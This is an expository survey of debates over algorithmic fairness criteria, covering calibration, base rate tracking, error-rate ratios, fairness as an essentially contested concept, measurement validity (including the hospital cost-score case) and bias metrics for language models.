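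Calibration can conflict with the popular idea that an algorithm should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. Only an algorithm that considers which room a person is in can be calibrated. Hedden would keep calibration and let the algorithm use group membership.

The second step is the easiest to resist. Race and sex affect both how others treat people and what the records contain, whereas nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and a person's room does not affect their coin. Hedden grants this but replies that a single fair system that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is true of a criterion meant for all groups, but someone who requires equal error rates only between groups with a history of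 injustice can accept everything about the coins. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar reply, that the criteria are not necessary for every system but may be necessary for some of the systems most used today.

Hedden's conclusion covers only predictions, not how people use them, and it allows that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. If decisions based on a fair prediction have unjust effects, the remedy may be to change something other than the prediction, such as the cutoffs or the tax system.

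### What a score of 8 means for Emily

Others have questioned calibration, the one remaining criterion. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and sees no clear reason why algorithms should be different. An interviewer's rating of "strong candidate" might correspond to a 70 per cent chance of doing well for engineers and 60 per cent for lawyers, but few people would call the interviewer biased against either profession.

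In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) challenges the usual argument for calibration, that it makes scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Hu imagines a tool that gives a score of 8 to people in eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. Among people with that score, 80 per cent have the predicted outcome in each racial group and in each age group, but the figure is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. For Emily, a white woman aged 20 who scores 8, the figure is therefore 80 per cent if she is grouped by race or by age, but 67.5 per cent if she is grouped by sex.

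| Emily considered as | Share of such people who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| a white person | 80% |
| a 20-year-old | 80% |
| a woman | 67.5% |
| a white woman aged 20 | 70% |

Each figure is correct, and calibration by race does not make the first one Emily's real chance. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates do not determine which one applies to that person. Developers cannot solve this by calibrating a tool for every group, because for any imperfect tool, one can define a group containing only the people it gets wrong, and the tool's scores will not be calibrated for that group.

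Hu adds that the usual argument would still fail if we knew the right group for each person, because a judge who knew it could look up Emily's chance directly and would not need a guarantee about scores. A defender might instead claim that scores mean the same on average for Black and white people as groups, but Hu finds this "cold comfort" to the individuals concerned. Hu thinks philosophers overlooked the difficulty because they reasoned from cases like the coins, where each person has a room and no other characteristics, so nobody can ask which group counts.

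This seems to defeat the promise about individuals. It is a weaker objection to using calibration as a check, which Hu leaves open. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that men with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time, while women with that score reoffended less than 50 per cent of the time, about as often as men with a score of five. Judges who take the scores at face value will therefore detain too many women, and we can tell this without knowing any particular woman's true chance of reoffending.

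### Averages that follow base rates

In 2022 Benjamin Eva proposed replacing calibration with base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva argued for it with a case about drivers. In a version with simpler numbers, half of the young drivers and half of the old drivers get a risk score of 5 per cent, and the rest get 10 per cent.

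| Score | Young drivers who have an accident | Old drivers who have an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% | 11% |
| Average of 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

Neither score is calibrated within the age groups. The lower score overstates the risk of old drivers relative to young ones and the higher score understates it, so the errors cancel out. Eva considers such a tool fair to both age groups because it does not systematically favour either. Hu objects that a careful old driver who pays too much does not benefit when careless old drivers pay too little.

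The coin example cannot settle the disagreement between Eva and Hedden, because its scores also satisfy base rate tracking. The average score in each room is 0.5, which equals the base rate. Stewart and colleagues proved that every calibrated score satisfies this criterion.

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva, 2024) splits base rate tracking into two requirements. The gap between average scores must be no larger than the gap between base rates, and no smaller. The first requirement resembles Dwork and colleagues' idea that treatment may differ only as much as people do. Eva illustrates the second with women who reoffend much less than men but receive similar predictions. Against the second, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airport security, where everyone's bags are scanned although passengers pose different risks, and many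 people would think it less fair to search only some of them.

Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios. If the base rates are 0.4 and 0.2, average scores of 0.5 and 0.3 match only the difference, while 0.5 and 0.25 match only the ratio.

Eva also argues that comparing groups avoids a weakness in individual fairness, which needs a measure of how similar two people are. If a second algorithm supplies the measure by finding the traits that best predict the outcome, somebody must check that this algorithm is fair. Using individual fairness for that check would require another similarity measure, which would need its own check, and so on. Equally accurate models may also select different traits and so give different measures of similarity. Base rates don't involve this choice, but they do require trustworthy records of outcomes.

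In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose another weakened form of calibration, called Spanning. Unlike base rate tracking, Spanning can be satisfied at the same time as equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

### Unequal errors as a warning

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration and equal predictive values are poorly suited to measuring fairness, because they concern what to believe and fairness usually concerns what to do. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the verdicts differ because wrongly convicting someone is much worse than wrongly making them pay damages.

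In another of Hellman's examples, a professor gives an exam to 100 women and 100 men. About three-quarters of the students who get an A are well prepared, among both women and men, and a C is also about equally reliable for both sexes. Yet 22 of the 38 well-prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of the 66 well-prepared women. An employer can trust the grades equally, but a well-prepared man has far more reason to complain than a well-prepared woman.

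Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's figures, it is 45 to 28 for Black defendants, or about 1.6, and 23 to 48 for white defendants, or about 0.5. The difference suggests that wrongful detention counts as less serious for Black defendants than for white defendants, though Hellman accepts, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel, that this can mislead. In the example of the judge with a single cutoff, the ratios are about 1.1 and 0.3, although the judge weighs mistakes the same way for everyone.

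For this reason, Hellman regards unequal ratios as evidence of unfairness, but not as unfair in themselves. They give an institution a reason to spend money on checking its data, since arrests reflect policing as well as crime. An institution with accurate data can still compound an earlier injustice. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them makes no factual mistake, but it uses a wrong done to them as a reason to keep them in prison.

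Hellman argues that the error ratios show how the gap in base rates affects people, which makes it more important to get the data right, even if the gap itself already gives the same warning. Hellman and Hedden disagree less than it first appears, since neither thinks that unequal errors are unfair in themselves.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone come closer to saying that they can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their reason depends on actual history, especially when past injustice caused the poor performance, and need not apply in every imaginable world. The coin-predicting algorithm passes this test even though it makes twice as many mistakes in room B, because the people there are not disadvantaged and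 nobody could predict their coins any better. A lender would fail the test if its predictions were less accurate for a group that banks used to exclude and it could buy better data.

This view fits many people's reactions to real cases better than a rule for all possible groups does. Applying it requires much more than a table of results, because someone has to establish why the model does worse for the group, what would have to be given up to improve it, and how large a loss to everyone else is unreasonable.

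### Complaints that compare nobody

All these arguments are about how one group fares compared with another. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished such comparative claims from non-comparative ones, where what a person is due does not depend on how others are treated. In Hellman's exam example, a prepared man who gets a C might make the comparative complaint that prepared women do better, or the non-comparative one that he deserved an A regardless of how the women did. He might also claim a right to the most accurate exam available, but Hellman doubts that anyone has such a right.

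Parity criteria do not cover the second kind of complaint. A test that wrongly rejects half of the capable applicants in every group satisfies equal opportunity, and a coin toss would fully satisfy separation.

Inaccuracy can also be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose old records include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so its algorithm marks down the next Jamila for no good reason. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue that such arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when it shuts a person out everywhere, though it is not one in itself. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses one good borrower in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five refuse one good borrower in 100,000, but if they all use the same model, they all refuse one in ten. Error rates could be equal across groups in both cases.

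Other complaints concern how an institution reaches its decision. Some people object to judging a person by statistics about others like them, although a rule against this would exclude nearly all prediction, including most predictions by human experts. Some want a human to decide, because a machine cannot appreciate moral reasons or give the person a hearing. But human discretion has risks too. In a study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations were more likely to override them and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

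A person may also object that nobody can explain the decision. They might want an account of the training data, an audit of the system's accuracy, or the factors that counted most in their own case. Only the last would help a rejected applicant contest a mistake or know what to change. Every parity criterion would give the same result for two lenders that made identical decisions about the same people, even if only one could state its reasons.

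A system can be consistent and give reasons for its decisions and still be unfair. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an automatic system that fines every speeding driver under the same published rule. The system favours nobody and anyone can understand it, but it fines even a driver rushing to visit a sick relative in hospital, when a police officer might have let the driver go.

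## 2019 to 2026: fairness as a disputed idea that measures capture only in part

The arguments about coins and drivers rely on cases that most people would judge the same way. In real disputes about selection, the two sides can have the same figures and still disagree about what is fair. Since about 2019 several researchers have explained this by calling fairness an essentially contested concept, one whose meaning people dispute because they hold different values. The term comes from a 1950s philosophy paper, which set stricter conditions for applying it than most later users mention.

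### A championship with no scoreboard

Gallie (1956) began *Essentially Contested Concepts* with two arguments about a picture. People who disagree about whether it was painted in oils know what would settle the matter, because they agree on what "oils" means, but those who disagree about whether it is a work of art may not agree on what "work of art" means.

Gallie invented a championship to explain how the second kind of argument can be both endless and reasonable. Teams play a game like skittles, with no points, no official judges and no end to the season. One team bowls mainly for speed and another for direction. Each has supporters who call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. Everyone can see which team has the most supporters, but the other teams' supporters don't take this as proof that they are wrong.

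For a concept to be essentially contested in this way, Gallie required seven things:

1. It praises a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their reasons.
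6. All sides accept the authority of an original example that they are trying to follow.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps them to sustain or develop what the example achieved.

The last two answer the objection that the two sides may be arguing only out of confusion. If one team only wants to bowl fast and another only wants to bowl straight, they may be playing different games. A shared example gives both teams the same thing to disagree about.

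Fairness easily meets the first four conditions. Calling an admissions round fair praises it, and people who do so care about several things and rank them differently. Thorndike gave priority to each group's share of places, and Cole to the chances of applicants who would succeed. Nobody in 1966 could have predicted that auditors would later want separate figures for older women and young men. The fifth condition holds for Thorndike, who knew that his definition would always conflict with Cleary's, but not for a developer who knows of only one check and calls a model fair because it passes.

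The sixth condition is the hardest to meet, since no single admissions round or court case is the model everyone tries to follow. But Gallie applied it loosely. For democracy he accepted a long, vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, and the campaigns against segregated schools and workplaces could serve the same purpose for fair selection, at least in the United States. It is also uncertain whether fairness meets the seventh condition. The dispute over COMPAS, the criminal risk score, led to theorems that both sides can use, but Cole and Zieky found the results of the test researchers' long dispute disappointing. Gallie was unsure whether the competition over "democracy" would improve democracy or just inflame conflicts between nations.

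So fairness fits the conditions about as well as democracy, Gallie's own example. But not every dispute about fairness is essential. Part of the disagreement between Cleary and Thorndike, for example, disappears once one separates the test from its use.

Gallie thought the related idea of social justice had only two rival descriptions, one based on rewarding merit and the other on cooperating to give everyone a decent life. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, count six conceptions of justice and compare them by what people are owed, on what basis, and who should receive it. They then redesign COMPAS to fit different conceptions. On a strictly capitalist view, the system would put a price on liberty, as the American bail market already does to some extent. A socialist version would start from the needs that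 detention interrupts, such as keeping a job or a home. Comparing error rates would be of little use in either design.

### One concept and several conceptions

In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books, Ronald Dworkin used fairness to explain how people can share an idea and still disagree about it. Suppose he tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects them to apply the instruction to situations he hasn't thought of. If a child convinces him that something he considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction already covered it. He has given his children the concept of fairness, whereas telling them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics would have given them a particular conception of it.

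On this account, people share the concept of fairness if they agree on many standard cases of unfairness and use those cases to test harder ones. Their conceptions of fairness differ when they have different theories of why the standard cases are unfair.

A college can tell its software team to "choose students fairly" or to "make the true positive rates equal". The first instruction makes the team responsible for working out what fairness requires. The second is easier to check, but if the rates depend on harsh marking of one group, the college may still be unfair even though the team did as it was told. Dworkin also assumed that one conception can be better than another, and that people who try to act fairly can fail. Someone can therefore accept that fairness is contested without thinking that every definition is equally good.

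### From the idea to the formula

Jacobs and Wallach use this kind of distinction to explain the disputes over fairness criteria. Fairness is a construct that people understand in several ways, and two formulas are rival measures of it only if they are meant to express the same understanding. In the COMPAS dispute, equal error rates and equal predictive values expressed different understandings, so better data could not have shown that one measured fairness more accurately than the other.

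The formulas themselves have the same problem. Jacobs and Wallach criticise one framework for individual fairness that selects people by their "quality" and assumes that quality can be calculated accurately, although people dispute what it is. Group criteria need categories such as race and gender, whose meanings vary between cultures and over time. An institution without records of people's race or gender may be tempted to infer them from other data, which Jacobs and Wallach think is likely to cause harm of its own.

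Their line between disputes about measurement and disputes about values is useful but not sharp, and they accept that values enter into measurement too. For example, two colleges could both believe in Thorndike's principle and disagree about the pass mark. Cole's Case B showed that the choice of pass mark, though it looks technical, can greatly change how many minority applicants get in.

### Health costs and arrests

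Social scientists check whether a measure captures the intended construct by testing its reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality gave 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have improved that much, which suggests that the scores were unreliable.

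Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds.

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive should usually have a higher social and economic status than a barista |
| Content | Does the measure include everything relevant, and only that? | Income alone leaves out wealth and education |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher whom the principal and parents praise should not get a very low score |
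| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | A measure of status should not match gender exactly |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that it does not use? | Height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | People of lower status should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools that use test scores to judge teachers may encourage them to teach to the test |

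American hospitals provide the best-known example of a measure that failed several of these checks. Many offer extra care to patients with complex illnesses, and use software that predicts patients' future costs to choose who gets it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such product using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score was calibrated for costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

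The main reason was unequal access to care. Suppose two patients each need $10,000 of treatment, but one can't easily get to a clinic and receives only $7,000 worth. A programme that takes patients who cost more than $8,000 will accept only the other. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, the score lacked discriminant validity because it reflected access to care as well as illness. It lacked predictive validity because equal scores didn't correspond to equal health.

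Jacobs and Wallach also point out that only 18 per cent of the patients selected for the programme were Black. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because Black patients made up only about 12 per cent of the sample. The software selected them at roughly one and a half times the rate of white patients, so a check for independence would have suggested that it favoured them. Researchers saw the problem only when they compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that treating equally sick patients alike would have raised the Black share to about 47 per cent.

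Arrest is a similar stand-in for crime. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to one. In the earlier example, two groups reoffended equally often, but the police caught two-thirds of the reoffenders in the first group and one-third in the second. A tool that predicted these arrests perfectly would satisfy both separation and sufficiency when checked against arrests, but it would miss twice the share of reoffenders in the second group as in the first. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing it with other risk tools wouldn't help, because many of those also use arrests and would give similar results. Researchers can't check the tool against actual crime, as the hospital researchers could with patients' illnesses, because nobody has a record of every crime.

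### Equal selection rates under the same checks

The checks also apply to a fairness criterion such as independence, when it is used to measure whether a college admits people fairly. Independence has some face validity, because a college that admits half of one group and a third of another looks as if it may be unfair. But its content validity is weak, because a model can satisfy it by choosing women at random at the same rate as it selects men, as Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) point out in *This Thing Called Fairness*.

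To test discriminant validity, suppose the college in the opening example starts advertising in schools that many members of group 2 attend. Another 100 people from that group apply, and the college finds room for 10 of them. Its admission rate for group 2 falls from 32 per cent to 21 per cent (42 of 200), and the gap with group 1 grows from 18 to 29 points, even though ten more people from group 2 have a place and nobody has lost one. The measure therefore reflects who applies as well as how the college treats them. It also contradicts the reasonable hypothesis that inviting more people from group 2 to apply does not make a college less fair to that group.

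Convergent validity is hard to assess because there is no established measure of fairness to compare with. One could test predictive validity by checking whether colleges with larger gaps lose more discrimination cases, but American courts treat such gaps as evidence, so some of the correlation would come from the courts' own use of the gaps.

Reliability depends on group size, and combining characteristics makes groups very small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* gives a European example in which six characteristics, including ethnic background (nine categories) and nationality or locality (twelve), define 2,592 groups. If a group has ten applicants and each has an even chance of admission, then about a third of the time its selection rate will be either 30 per cent or lower, or 70 per cent or higher.

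Some remedies create new problems. Michael Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the data. A gap of 70 percentage points for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the records counts as 0.007, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. If an institution collects more records until the group makes up 20 per cent, the same gap counts as 0.14 and exceeds the tolerance. The measure therefore gives the institution a reason not to collect data that might improve its model.

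*The Intersectionality Problem* suggests testing whether a model works well enough for every group, allowing for chance. Suppose the standard is 70 per cent accuracy and the model is right about 75 of the 100 people in a group. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the true figure could be on either side of the standard. A regulator who presumes models fair until proven otherwise would pass this one, but one who presumes them unfair would not. The proposal deals with a statistical problem partly by changing the conception of fairness from equal results across groups, as in the usual criteria, to good enough results for every group.

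The same work objects that independence can reward predictions that the decision-maker knows to be wrong. This is a serious fault if fairness means giving places to the people who will succeed, but not if it means that each group has an equal claim to them. Independence is a reasonably good measure of whether groups of applicants get equal shares, but a poor measure of most other things people mean by fair admission.

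### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turned discriminant validity into a statistical test. It addresses the suspicion that an algorithm meant to predict one thing, such as success at law school, actually predicts another, such as race. The version for several outcomes works like this:

1. Choose some outcomes that the algorithm may legitimately predict and one that it may not.
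2. For each outcome, use a separate set of records to convert the algorithm's scores into probabilities that fit that outcome.
3. For each person, rank the outcomes by how well these probabilities predicted them.
4. Pass the algorithm if the forbidden outcome ranks worse than chance would explain.

A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may simply have been too small.

Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would have above-median grades in their first year. The legitimate outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but failed when it was race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91 per cent of people. A version Coston trained to hide race also failed. COMPAS failed when the forbidden outcome was being under 25,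 and narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

The 91 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because 93 per cent of the people in these records are white. A score with no information about race would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white, which is a good guess for the 93 per cent who are. About half the students have first-year grades above the median, so an uninformative score could give each student only a 50 per cent chance of being above it. Such a score would also fail the test. Coston intended the second step to remove the effect of different base rates, but much of that effect seems to remain.

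Coston reports better evidence in another figure, which suggests that the model separates people by race better than by grades. If one picks a white and a non-white person at random, the white person has the higher score about 89 per cent of the time. If one picks a student whose first-year grades are above the median and one whose grades are not, the first has the higher score only 63 per cent of the time. These percentages don't depend on how many people are white.

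### What other disciplines mean by fairness

Lawyers and social scientists use "fairness" for questions that no check on a score can answer. Mulligan and colleagues collected these uses because researchers from different fields kept misunderstanding one another. To a lawyer, fairness can mean that a person sees the evidence, can correct it and gets a hearing. Social scientists ask how institutions produced differences between groups, and some object to treating race as a fixed attribute that an analyst can remove from a table.

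Mathematicians have long studied how to divide a cake fairly. If one person cuts and the other chooses, neither should prefer the other's share. Voting theorists list conditions that a fair election should meet, such as counting every vote the same, and prove that no system can meet certain sets of them.

Mulligan and colleagues also cover philosophers' theories of virtue, duty and consequences, but they go too far in saying that utilitarians must regard the action that does the most good as the fairest. A utilitarian could admit that giving the disabled person in Sen's example a small share of the income is unfair and still recommend it.

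They suggest treating the statistical criteria as measures of particular kinds of unfairness that a reasonable system should usually avoid. This claim is weaker than saying that fairness requires meeting the criteria, and it is close to Hellman's view of unequal error rates as a warning. It also fits the hospital software, where equal costs at equal scores ruled out one kind of unfairness but left another undetected.

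### Is fairness impossible?

Researchers often call the conflict between separation and sufficiency the "impossibility of fairness". In 2018 Ben Green and Lily Hu objected to the phrase. The theorems prove that certain mathematical conditions cannot all hold. Concluding that fairness is impossible also requires assuming that fairness means meeting all of them, which no theorem establishes. Green and Hu are right about the name, but the college must still choose which rates to equalise. It could also offer a preparatory year or change its marking, but someone who reads the theorem as a limit on fairness itself may overlook such remedies.

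In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues traced the problem to abstraction, the habit of designing software to work without reference to its surroundings. They described five "traps", including the framing trap, in which designers leave out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. An audit of the tool alone would find equal rates, but if judges follow 90 per cent of these recommendations for one group and 60 per cent for the other, they release 72 people from the first group and 48 from the second.

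In the formalism trap, designers assume that mathematics can express the whole meaning of an idea like fairness, although part of that meaning is procedural and open to dispute. The other traps are moving a tool to a setting it does not suit, overlooking how it changes the behaviour of people around it, and assuming that technology is the right solution.

Every measure leaves something out. The objection that a formula ignores its context is therefore strong only when the critic can point to the missing fact, as with the judges, and explain how it would change the verdict.

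### What the public understands and prefers

If experts disagree about values, the views of the people the decisions affect seem relevant. In 2019 Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause asked online participants to compare pairs of algorithms, and inferred from their choices which criterion came closest to each person's idea of fairness. Independence was the best match for predicting both criminal risk and skin cancer, and remained so when the researchers explained the alternatives.

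In another experiment from that year, Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked people how to divide loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to those rates, so that someone with a rate of 90 per cent would get nine times as much as someone with a rate of 10 per cent. This result differs from the previous experiment's, perhaps partly because a sum of money can be divided between people and a diagnosis cannot.

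People may also misunderstand the rules they are judging. In 2020, Debjani Saha and colleagues tested how well people understood independence, equal opportunity and equalized odds, in surveys of 147 and 349 people. Participants with more education understood the rules better, and those who understood a rule well tended to like it less. A poll of people's preferences that doesn't test their understanding could therefore overstate support for all the rules.

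People also care about how they reach a decision. Mulligan and colleagues cite work by Lee and Baykal in which people did not always prefer a mathematically optimal division to one they had negotiated. Views of fairness also vary between countries. Dai and Xiao cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour rewards in proportion to contribution, while those from collectivist cultures gave more weight to equality and need, especially within their own group.

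### Measuring a disputed idea anyway

Jacobs and Wallach ask only that researchers state which understanding of a construct they are using. Some traditions in social science are stricter and accept a measure only after people have agreed on a single understanding, a standard under which nobody could measure fairness. Under the weaker rule, a college could announce that it owes an equal chance of admission to everyone who would graduate within six years, and publish its estimated true positive rates. Critics could then reject the principle, or accept it and dispute the estimates, and it would be clear which they were doing.

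Dai and Xiao go further and defend keeping several measures that contradict one another, partly because each measure records a different part of a complex idea. They borrow Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which have no single feature in common, although each game resembles some of the others. If fairness is like this, dropping a measure loses information. But even a large set of measures can leave something out. A college could compute every rate from its two confusion matrices and still not know whether it gave rejected applicants a hearing.

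They also argue that training a model to meet conflicting goals stops it from relying on shortcuts that work for only one of them. In one example, a medical imaging model with a privacy constraint did 5 per cent better at outside hospitals and 2 per cent worse on its own test data. This is evidence that an extra constraint can help a model cope with new data, but it is weaker evidence about fairness because the example doesn't involve two conflicting fairness criteria.

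One objection is that contradictory measures would confuse regulators. Dai and Xiao reply that a regulator can set a small tolerance for each measure, as Bell and colleagues did in their tests on 18 datasets. Another objection is that the benefit comes from the variety of measures, not the contradictions between them. Dai and Xiao largely concede this, but think that measures which represent people's actual values will almost always conflict somewhere.

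Dai and Xiao also want each measure to come with a document explaining what it measures, where it fails and whose values it leaves out. For equal selection rates at the college, that document would have to mention that the figure can get worse when the college persuades more people from group 2 to apply.

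## 2020 to 2026: catalogues for language models and other generative systems

Every criterion described so far applies to a score or a decision about a particular person. A language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next word, produces text instead. People use the same model to draft letters, answer medical questions and write stories. Suppose a lecturer asks one for two recommendation letters, and it calls a male student "brilliant" and an equally good female student "hard-working". She could lose a place because of her letter, but the letter doesn't fit into a confusion matrix, because it is neither an admission nor a rejection and there is no correct letter to compare it with.

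It can also be unclear who is affected. A model's joke about old people may harm old people who never see it, while a model that misunderstands a dialect works poorly for users who write in it.

Generated images lack even group labels, because the people in them don't exist and have no recorded gender. To check whether an image model draws too few women as chief executives, researchers often have another program guess the gender of each figure. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that such guesses can validly measure discrimination against women, but not discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people. They also consider the guessing illegitimate, because it treats gender as something a machine can read from a face. They would allow it only where it helps to fight discrimination and no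 other reasonable method would work.

### 146 papers on "bias"

Researchers in language technology have mostly written about "bias" rather than fairness. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on bias and compares the harm each cited as its motivation with the harm it measured or tried to reduce. It distinguishes allocational harms, where a system distributes things like loans or jobs unfairly, from representational harms, where a system stereotypes, demeans or ignores a group.

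| Concern | Papers giving it as a reason | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

(A paper can appear in several rows. Another 20 were surveys or frameworks.)

The first row has the clearest mismatch. Many papers warned that a model's stereotypes might affect the screening of job applications, but measured the stereotypes without studying any screening. About a third gave no ethical reason, and some of these discussed only how well a system performed.

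Papers also used the same words for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that a system associates African American names with unpleasant words, that it detects different emotions in a sentence when the name changes, or that it rates tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first two problems concern people mentioned in a text and the third concerns the people who write it, so fixing one may not fix the others.

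The measurements can still be useful despite the mismatch. Blodgett and colleagues recommended treating representational harms as wrong in their own right. Researchers who accept this can study stereotypes without claiming anything about jobs, but they must still explain whom the stereotypes harm and why.

### Embeddings, probabilities and generated text

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) listed 26 metrics and sorted them by what an auditor has to read from the model. Verma and Rubin had similarly sorted fairness criteria for decisions by the information needed to check them.

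The first class uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. Words used in similar ways have similar embeddings, and a quantity called the cosine measures how similar they are. The Word Embedding Association Test, which researchers adapted from a psychological test of unconscious associations, starts with a value for each gendered word a:

s(a) = average cosine between a and career words − average cosine between a and family words.

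If "he" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the career words and 0.2 with the family words, its value is the difference, 0.3. If "man" gets 0.1, "she" −0.1 and "woman" −0.3, the masculine words average 0.2 and the feminine words −0.2. Dividing the difference between these averages, 0.4, by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.22, gives an effect size of about 1.8. An effect size of zero would mean no difference in association. However, several studies have found that associations in embeddings are only weakly or inconsistently related to how a system behaves in use.

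A second class uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words. The log-probability bias score compares two pronouns in a sentence such as "___ is an engineer", after dividing each pronoun's probability by its probability when the occupation is blank too:

score = log(p_he / prior_he) − log(p_she / prior_she).

With probabilities of 0.6 for "he" and 0.1 for "she", and priors of 0.3 and 0.2, the score is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.4. Dividing by the priors removes the model's general tendency toward one pronoun, leaving only the effect of the word "engineer". But a model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 in both sentences would score zero, although it rates "he" three times as likely as "she". Gallegos and colleagues count a similar default to masculine words in translation programs among the harms that metrics should address.

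Metrics of the third kind need only the text a model writes, so outsiders can apply them to commercial models whose inner workings are secret. One of them, the co-occurrence bias score, is defined for a word w as log[P(w | masculine words nearby) / P(w | feminine words nearby)]. If "brilliant" makes up 3 of every 1,000 words near masculine terms and 1 of every 1,000 near feminine ones, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. The score ignores how the word is used, so "she is not brilliant" raises the feminine figure as much as "she is brilliant". Results can also change, or even reverse, with settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's output.

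The survey also sets out five general conditions for fairness in language models, two of which can conflict. One requires a neutral word to be equally likely whichever group the text mentions. The other requires each word to appear with each group as often as it does in some reference collection. If "nurse" appears nine times as often with women as with men in that collection, no model can meet both. Someone has to decide whether the model should reproduce that pattern or remove it.

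Sorting metrics by access hides this choice, but it has proved popular. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) presented another taxonomy a few months later, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three classes. There is more agreement here than there was among surveys of decision criteria about where to put calibration, probably because what an auditor can read is a practical matter and doesn't depend on anyone's values.

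### Whether the older criteria carry over

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose language model cannot meet any nontrivial fairness criterion of the traditional kind. A lender can delete the gender column from its records, but ordinary writing is full of clues about people. In their example, Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Removing the country from the sentence also removes the hint that she speaks Portuguese, the language of Brazil.

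General-purpose models also make fairness definitions harder to apply. Group criteria compare people within some population, but these models serve many populations at once. Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity for every use. Removing information about gender might be appropriate in lending but would make medical advice worse. Two components that are each fair can form an unfair system when one uses the other's output. A search engine can give competing websites on coffee roasting a fair share of visitors, but a model that explains how to roast coffee may send visitors to none of them.

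Much of this applies to simpler systems as well, because the difficulty comes from wanting one guarantee to hold everywhere. For example, a rule that recommends every applicant with a degree satisfies independence in a city where half of each group has a degree, but not in a city where 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other have degrees.

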